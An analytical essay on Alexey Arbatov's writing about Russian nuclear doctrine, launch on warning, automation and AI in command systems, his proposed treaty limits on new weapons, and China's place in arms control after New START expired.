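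He is especially scathing about a 2023 proposal in the Russian press to strike countries that help Ukraine, after warning "all people of good will" to leave the target areas. He points out that such a warning would reveal where and when the attack was coming and encourage the enemy to strike first. He also criticises Russia's decision that year to put tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, where conventional missiles could reach them with little warning. Yet he concedes that Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine have worked to some extent, since NATO has not sent its own forces to fight.

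### Putin's 2018 remarks and later doctrine

In October 2018, at the Valdai forum in Sochi, Putin said that Russian doctrine had no provision for a preventive strike. He said Russia would use nuclear weapons only when it knew for certain that it was under attack, which would take "a few seconds" to establish. Arbatov interpreted this as essentially a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union had made that promise in 1982, and Russia had withdrawn it in 1993.

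Arbatov qualified this reading, noting that Russia's written doctrine still allowed a nuclear response to some conventional attacks and that Putin might have meant only strategic missiles. He wrote that the importance of the remarks would depend on whether the next version of the doctrine reflected them.

Russia's 2020 nuclear policy kept the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. In December 2022, Putin declined to promise that Russia would never use nuclear weapons first. He argued that a country that ruled out first use under all circumstances would not be the second to use them either, because a nuclear strike on its territory would leave it with very limited means of retaliating.

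The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Putin approved that November, goes further. It allows nuclear use if a conventional attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* contrasts this with the 2020 wording, which required a threat to "the very existence of the state". In November 2026 Anatoly Antonov, a former ambassador to Washington, told the state news service Vesti that Russia had never said it would not use nuclear weapons first.

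By Arbatov's test, the remarks therefore changed little. In 2023 he tried to explain Putin's refusal, partly by arguing that launch on warning can become a first strike. If conventional weapons were already hitting Russia's radars and missile bases, the president might launch nuclear missiles before any were on their way to Russia.

The 2024 text makes this more plausible. Since 2020, Russian policy has allowed nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking the country. The new version also allows it if there is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles and they have crossed the Russian border, even if they are not nuclear-armed. But the document permits nuclear use in these cases without requiring it, and large waves of Ukrainian drones have since crossed the border without a nuclear response.

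### Automation and artificial intelligence

Arbatov has written very little about artificial intelligence. His clearest warning about machines, in *A New Era of Arms Control* (October 2019), concerns automation in general. He wrote that a local conflict could escalate out of control because of dual-purpose weapons or "automated command-control and information systems".

He supported this with a remark by Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, in a newspaper interview the month before. Shoigu had said that, at the current level of automation, there was "a high probability of error" in the command of military forces. This is weak support, because the quoted sentence mentions neither nuclear weapons nor AI, and Arbatov himself says that it exposed the danger only "implicitly". He also doesn't explain how an automated system would cause the escalation. The article mentions AI elsewhere,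 in connection with drones and unmanned underwater vehicles.

Arbatov discusses AI more explicitly in his 2020 article, but at hardly greater length. He is responding to two Russian scholars, Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov, who had argued that AI and other technologies make traditional arms control obsolete. He discusses most of these technologies in detail, but gives AI's effect on strategic stability one sentence, in which he calls it no less unpredictable than the effect of cyber weapons. He then turns to how treaties could cover AI-equipped weapons.

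Arbatov sees benefits as well as dangers in automation. In 2023 he counted automated command systems among the expensive equipment that would help Russia retaliate after a nuclear attack. The abstract of *Nuclear Disarmament as a Vanishing Scenery* (2025) lists "disruptive technologies" among the causes of the decay of arms control, but does not single out AI.

Arbatov's reported comments at a Moscow conference were not about AI, though a news report could give that impression. He said that without Russian-American dialogue on strategic stability, a world of many powers could slide into nuclear chaos, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then repeated the phrase "nuclear chaos". According to Antonov, a Reuters reporter, Ryabkov was asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition, and he said that it could, thanks to earlier work on nuclear deterrence.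 TASS's *Senior Russian diplomat calls for preventing 'nuclear chaos'* places the exchange at the Primakov Readings on 25 June, and Reuters (2024) confirms the year.

Arbatov used the phrase again in *Ядерное сдерживание и разоружение в полицентричном мире* (2024), an article he submitted five weeks later. There, the chaos would come from the collapse of arms control as power spreads to more states.

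An article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, written after the 2024 revision of Russian doctrine, describes the use of AI in the combat management of nuclear forces as "of particular importance" and warns that new technologies could be extremely destabilising. Arbatov has described a general danger from automated command, but he has not made this specific claim about AI.

Vulnerable silos and short flight times are enough to support his argument about launch on warning, but AI could still change the risks. If better software made false alarms ten times rarer in the calculation above, the chance that a crisis alarm was real would rise from 91% to 99%. There would be fewer chances to start a war by mistake, but officers would have more reason to trust each alarm, and someone in Petrov's position might be less willing to overrule one. Better software also couldn't tell an unauthorised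 launch from an authorised one, or give the president more time.

AI would strengthen Arbatov's argument if it helped an attacker to find mobile missiles, because those missiles make it safe to wait. He was not worried about this in 2020. He wrote that a reconnaissance satellite in low orbit passes over a given area less than once every ten hours, and that three or four of them could not locate Russia's 170 mobile missiles at the same moment. Hundreds of satellites, with software that could search their images within minutes, would undermine that reassurance. Arbatov argued that such a large increase would itself warn Russia of an attack, but it would be a less reliable warning if countries built large satellite fleets for everyday use.

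### The 2024 interview

All this is in tension with the 2024 interview, in which Arbatov said that nobody feared a strategic nuclear strike and credited past treaties for this. When Anufriev asked whether a scare like that of 1983 could happen again, Arbatov said that it could, but not at the level of strategic forces. He explained that although inspections had stopped, Russia could see that American submarines were operating normally and that the bombers were at their bases.

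The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Treaties can remove the reason for a planned disarming strike, but they cannot stop a satellite from raising a false alarm. Arbatov repeated in the same interview that such false alarms happen. Treaties also help indirectly, because a leader who thinks an attack is very unlikely is more inclined to dismiss an alarm, as in the quiet-times case above.

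In 2023 Arbatov had written that nuclear war was "more likely to happen today than ever before", with the possible exception of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Tactical weapons, his main worry in the interview, explain only part of this assessment, because he also believes that a limited strike would quickly lead to a massive exchange. If so, anyone who fears the use of tactical weapons should fear a strategic war almost as much.

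The conditions behind his confidence have since weakened. In June 2025, he discussed the possible loss of nuclear arms control in an article headlined "Strategic Stability on the Verge of Collapse", according to IMEMO's *Interview with Alexey Arbatov for "NG-Dipcourier"* (2025). New START, which he had called equally necessary for Russian and American security, expired in February 2026.

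## Which new weapons a treaty could limit, and whether China could join

Arbatov tried to prevent the expiry of New START without a successor in his October 2019 article *A New Era of Arms Control*. The treaty has since expired, and nothing has replaced it. He also warned about automated command in the article, but most of it argues that ordinary treaties can still limit most new weapons. He directs it at two groups of experts and officials, in Russia as well as in the United States.

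He calls one group "nuclear revanchists". They believe that after thirty years of arms cuts a nuclear war would no longer be a worldwide catastrophe, so a country could fight one and win. Some add that a few nuclear strikes, combined with conventional forces, could bring victory without a full nuclear exchange. The other group, the "nuclear revisionists", want to avoid nuclear war but think that treaties between Moscow and Washington are out of date. They point out that nine states now have nuclear weapons and that the old methods cannot control the newest arms. They would replace limits with discussions among many states about deterrence, transparency and predictability.

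Arbatov thinks the revisionists do more harm than the revanchists, who want no limits at all. Leaders like the revisionists' proposals, he says, because discussing them takes little expertise and no exhausting negotiations, and this gives the revanchists cover. His companion article, *Dreams and Realities of Arms Control* (2019), adds a third school, "idealists" who want to abolish nuclear weapons through a single treaty, which he considers impossible. He also says there that he doesn't mean "revisionist" as an insult and would accept "reformers".

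### The revisionist case

The scholars Karaganov and Suslov, whom Arbatov answered in 2020, set out the revisionist case in *Новое понимание и пути укрепления многосторонней стратегической стабильности* (2019). Their report followed a meeting of official and independent specialists at the Russian Foreign Ministry. The participants disagreed on many points, so the conclusions are the authors' own.

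They argue that precision missiles, missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons can now have strategic effects without being nuclear, which makes it almost impossible to calculate a balance or decide which weapons a treaty should cover. A Chinese buildup would also undermine the logic of limits that bind only two countries. They say Russia no longer needs equal numbers because its new weapons guarantee devastating retaliation for the next 10 to 15 years, whatever the United States builds.

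Karaganov and Suslov, like Arbatov, think that a deliberate nuclear war is unlikely but that an unintended one has become more likely. Their goal is "multilateral strategic stability", in which the nuclear powers can prevent any armed clash with one another. They recommend better communication between armed forces, talks about doctrine, and rules of conduct for areas such as cyber operations, space and artificial intelligence. They even wanted to extend New START temporarily, to keep its exchange of information.

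So the dispute is narrower than Arbatov's labels make it seem. It is about whether governments can trust each other's information without binding limits, and Arbatov says they cannot. For years Russia and the United States argued over the range of a Russian missile, the 9M729, and over whether American launchers in Romania and Poland were defensive. He thinks neither argument would have arisen if inspections under the INF and ABM treaties had continued.

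This is a good argument for inspections, but the INF Treaty also shows how a broken agreement can make the next one harder. Russia Matters surveyed experts for *Is Nuclear Arms Control Dead or Can New Principles Guide It?* (2019), including William Tobey, who once oversaw American policy on compliance with the INF Treaty. He thought it inconceivable that the US Senate would approve another treaty with Russia while Russian violations of earlier ones remained unresolved.

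### Does history cover software?

Arbatov answers the claim about technology with a historical example. In the 1970s and 1980s, missiles with several separately aimed warheads increased the number of warheads fivefold, while the number of missiles and bombers stayed the same. In 1991, START I dealt with these multiple-warhead missiles by letting inspectors examine the warheads on missiles, reducing the weight that missiles could carry, and banning the encryption of data from test flights. Warhead numbers eventually fell back to roughly the level of the late 1960s.

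Long-range cruise missiles were another shock, because they fly low and give little warning. The INF Treaty eliminated the ground-launched ones, and START I limited those on aircraft. The two governments found no way to verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, so they promised to deploy no more than 880 each. Arbatov says neither broke the promise.

These cases support Arbatov where the new weapon is a delivery vehicle. But the process was slow. The United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles 21 years before START I.

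Software doesn't fit this pattern well. Inspectors can count missiles and look under a nose cone, but they can't see from the outside how a drone chooses its targets, and its owner could change the code an hour after they leave. Arbatov doesn't claim that the historical precedents apply to software, and his own list of past failures suggests that they don't. For example, negotiators never managed to limit missile accuracy, which, like the behaviour of an autonomous drone, depends largely on the guidance system inside the vehicle.

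START I still offers some encouragement. Its ban on encrypting test data let each side see how the other's missiles performed, which is closer to checking behaviour than to counting objects. Both governments also kept their promise about missiles at sea without any verification, at a time when wider treaties gave them a reason to do so. This supports Arbatov's view that rules for new technologies will be easier to agree on while nuclear arms control continues, and "unthinkable" without it.

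### Arbatov's limits, weapon by weapon

Arbatov proposes some form of control for nearly every new weapon:

| Weapon | Proposed limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range hypersonic gliders | Count them under the ceilings for strategic missiles, whether nuclear or conventional | As for strategic missiles |
| Cruise missiles on bombers, range above 600 km | Count the missiles, instead of one warhead per bomber | Airfield inspections |
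| Ground-launched missiles, range above 500 km | A ceiling on numbers | INF-style inspections |
| Cruise missiles on ships and submarines | Notice of large unscheduled departures from port | None for the missiles themselves |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Count it like a submarine-launched missile, or cancel it | As for submarine missiles |
| Drones, with or without AI | Control by type of vehicle and maximum tested range | Not specified |
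| Anti-satellite weapons | Ban tests against real targets in space | Not specified |
| Cyber attacks on nuclear command | A mutual promise not to carry them out | None |

Gliders are the easiest new weapons for a treaty to limit, because they ride on ballistic missiles that inspectors already know how to count. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list Russia's 12 Avangards with its other intercontinental missiles. A ceiling would limit how many gliders could confuse Russia's radars, but it would not give Russia more warning of each one.

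The ground-launched category includes Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered Russian cruise missile. Russia tested it in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 km, but Kristensen and Korda think it is probably several years from deployment. Governments therefore still have time to limit it before it is deployed.

The bomber rule would have the largest immediate effect, since Arbatov expects it to force cuts of hundreds of weapons. Critics object that countries need many conventional cruise missiles for local wars. Arbatov replies that the American and Russian campaigns in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria did not require such long ranges or large stocks, and that the great powers would need stocks that large only to attack each other. Russia has weakened that reply by using strategic bombers in its long bombing campaign against Ukraine.

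Arbatov doubts that Russia needs Poseidon and suggests cancelling it "in exchange for some concessions", which he doesn't specify. Limits on American missile defence are the obvious candidate, and he cites a precedent from 1972, when the Soviet Union limited its strategic missiles and the United States limited its missile defences. Russia would give up little in such a trade if its new weapons are as excessive as Arbatov believes, but for the same reason Washington might offer little in return. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar who took part in the Russia Matters survey, expected the United States to keep refusing any limits on missile defence, and President Trump has since promised a larger shield.

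Arbatov admits that the proposals for space and cyber weapons are modest. A test ban would help protect early-warning satellites and reduce debris, but states could keep the weapons they have, and some missile defence interceptors can also hit satellites. He compares the cyber promise to an earlier Russian-American commitment not to aim missiles at each other, which nobody could verify either. He still considers the cyber promise worth making, because neither government wants a third country or a terrorist group to trick it into a nuclear war.

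### What a range rule leaves out

Arbatov's October rule for drones is the only one that mentions AI, and it applies equally to drones with and without it. This makes "AI drones" manageable, though three months earlier, in the Russia Matters survey, he had named them among the issues that might be impossible to deal with for the time being.

Limiting range makes sense if the worry is a strike from one country's territory deep into another's. But a treaty on long-range weapons would not have covered the drones that Ukraine launched at Russian bombers in June 2025, which needed very little range because they took off from nearby trucks.

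Suppose two countries each have 100 drones with a tested range of 3,000 km. One country's drones return home if they lose contact with their operators, while the other's carry on and choose their own targets. Under the treaty, the two fleets would count as equal. In a crisis, the second fleet would be far more dangerous because its own government might be unable to call it back.

A rule based on range could not cover software that has no vehicle, such as a program that searches satellite images for mobile missiles or the automated command systems that Arbatov warned about in the same article. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems. They say analysts assume it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and does not advise leaders on whether to launch. Counting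 missiles or drones would not show whether AI's role had changed.

The revisionists have the better argument on AI and autonomous weapons. Andrey Kortunov (2019), in *Is There Life After Arms Control Death?*, argued that informal norms and codes of conduct may matter more for these weapons than formal agreements. Arbatov cites another of Kortunov's articles as an example of revisionism. But Kortunov also dismisses calls for an immediate move to multilateral arms control, which he thinks would probably take decades to build. A promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions, like Arbatov's cyber promise, could be useful even though nobody could fully verify it.

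### A wider definition of stability

In the 2019 article, Arbatov sums up his wider definition of strategic stability as "no incentives for any use of nuclear weapons". In his view, long-range conventional weapons, missile defences, space weapons and cyber weapons would be destabilising if they gave a government a reason to use nuclear weapons first, and states should limit them as much as possible.

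He also proposes that states reduce their conventional forces and keep them further apart, to make limited nuclear strikes less tempting. He says the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which is no longer in force, did this and made large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons possible.

The new definition covers the danger of unintended escalation much better than the old one, but it is harder to apply. Planners can judge whether a disarming strike is feasible by calculating what each side would have left afterwards, but they cannot calculate away the possibility that a government losing a conventional war would be tempted to use a single nuclear weapon. The definition also brings Arbatov close to Karaganov and Suslov, who want to prevent any clash between nuclear powers. He differs from them mainly in relying on verified limits on particular forces.

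### Could China join?

To the argument that two-country treaties are outdated, Arbatov replies by asking what made past agreements possible. He finds four conditions:

- The two states deter each other with nuclear weapons, so each becomes safer when the other makes cuts.
- Their forces are roughly equal. Deterrence doesn't require this, but no government will sign a treaty that confirms its rival's lead.
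- They limit comparable weapons, or trade limits on different ones.
- Each can verify what the other does.

Only Russia and the United States meet all four conditions. India, for example, worries about China and Pakistan and has no reason to bargain with France. The United States and China deter each other, but their forces are far from equal.

The first Trump administration wanted China to join both a replacement for the INF Treaty and the next strategic treaty. China reportedly had up to 2,000 conventional missiles of the ranges that the INF Treaty had banned. Arbatov reasoned that an equal ceiling at that level would allow Russia and the United States 2,000 missiles each, while a lower one would require China to destroy missiles for almost nothing in return. He calculated that equality in strategic weapons would require either Russia and the United States to cut their forces seven- or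 eightfold or China to build up by as much.

He then sketches a compromise in which the three countries would accept one ceiling on deployed weapons, at the New START level of 1,550. It would cover strategic missiles, the weapons on bombers, gliders, and all ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. Each country could choose its own mix, so China could add strategic missiles by giving up regional ones. He suggests a sub-ceiling of 500–600 strategic missiles and bombers to prevent a rapid Chinese buildup.

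Arbatov's sub-ceiling left China plenty of room in 2019, since he put its strategic force at about 140 missiles and bombers. Kristensen and Korda now list 475 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles and 72 for submarine missiles, a total of 547. That is almost four times Arbatov's figure but within his sub-ceiling. Some of the launchers are probably empty, because the Pentagon says only that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. If only 100 of the 320 new silos were counted, the total would be about 330.

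China would also find the overall ceiling of 1,550 weapons harder to accept than it would have in 2019. Arbatov counted about 240 nuclear weapons on its strategic and regional missiles that year. With 2,000 conventional regional missiles as well, China would have had to give up about 700 weapons. The SIPRI chapter assigns about 580 warheads to China's missiles today, so if China still has 2,000 conventional regional missiles, it would have to give up about 1,000 weapons. The treaty would also need a new counting rule, because New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles, and China is thought to keep all but about 34 of its 620 warheads in storage.

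Arbatov also argued that Russia and the United States still dominate. By his figures, their share of the world's nuclear weapons had "barely declined", from 98% in the early 1990s to 95% in 2010 and 92% in 2019. Kristensen and Korda now put it at almost 86%, so it has fallen as far in seven years as in the previous three decades. This is partly because the two countries have dismantled old warheads. Each country still has about three times as many warheads as the other seven nuclear states combined.

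Arbatov's forecasts for those seven were partly right. He expected no increase from Britain or France, but Britain raised its limit to 260 warheads in 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its stockpile. He warned that China could greatly expand its arsenal within 10 to 15 years, and it has done so sooner.

A two-country treaty therefore remains workable on Arbatov's conditions, but it has become harder for Washington to accept. Karaganov and Suslov predicted in 2019 that no American administration would be likely to agree to limits with Russia alone while China narrowed the gap, and that objection is stronger now.

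### After New START

In 2019 Arbatov urged the United States and Russia to keep INF-range missiles out of Europe, extend New START for five years and start work on its successor at once. They extended the treaty in 2021 but did not negotiate a successor. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia has also deployed the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, to Belarus.

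Before the limits expired, Putin offered to keep them for another year, and Moscow says Washington never replied. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that American officials denied there was an informal deal to observe the limits. Still, by late September there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) adds that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

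The arms control scholar Michael Krepon had suggested in the Russia Matters survey that the two countries might respect the limits without a treaty, as they had done before. The calm also fits Arbatov's forecast in the same survey. He expected few new deployments at first, because long-range weapons take years to build, and then a gradual slide into an unlimited arms race. But both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles much sooner, so their restraint does matter. They have lost information more quickly. Kristensen and Korda note that the treaty's expiry ended a source of official data that public estimates had relied on.

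Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The full text of their declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) points out that the promised dialogue also has no venue or agenda. China has consistently rejected a three-way reduction treaty.

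This does not meet Arbatov's 2019 standard for arms control, because he considered talks pointless unless they dealt with specific forces, weapons and inspections. It is much closer to what Karaganov and Suslov recommended, though they also wanted to keep New START's exchange of information.

Russia's position has since hardened. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said at the Doha Forum on 5 December that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). He said Russia respected China's refusal to join talks but could not ignore the arsenals of Britain and France, which are American allies. Those two countries agreed in 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which gives his argument some weight. Arbatov had argued in 2019 that neither superpower needed an arsenal to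 match the other nuclear states combined. By SIPRI's figures, the United States, Britain and France together have about 4,200 usable warheads, slightly fewer than Russia's 4,400.
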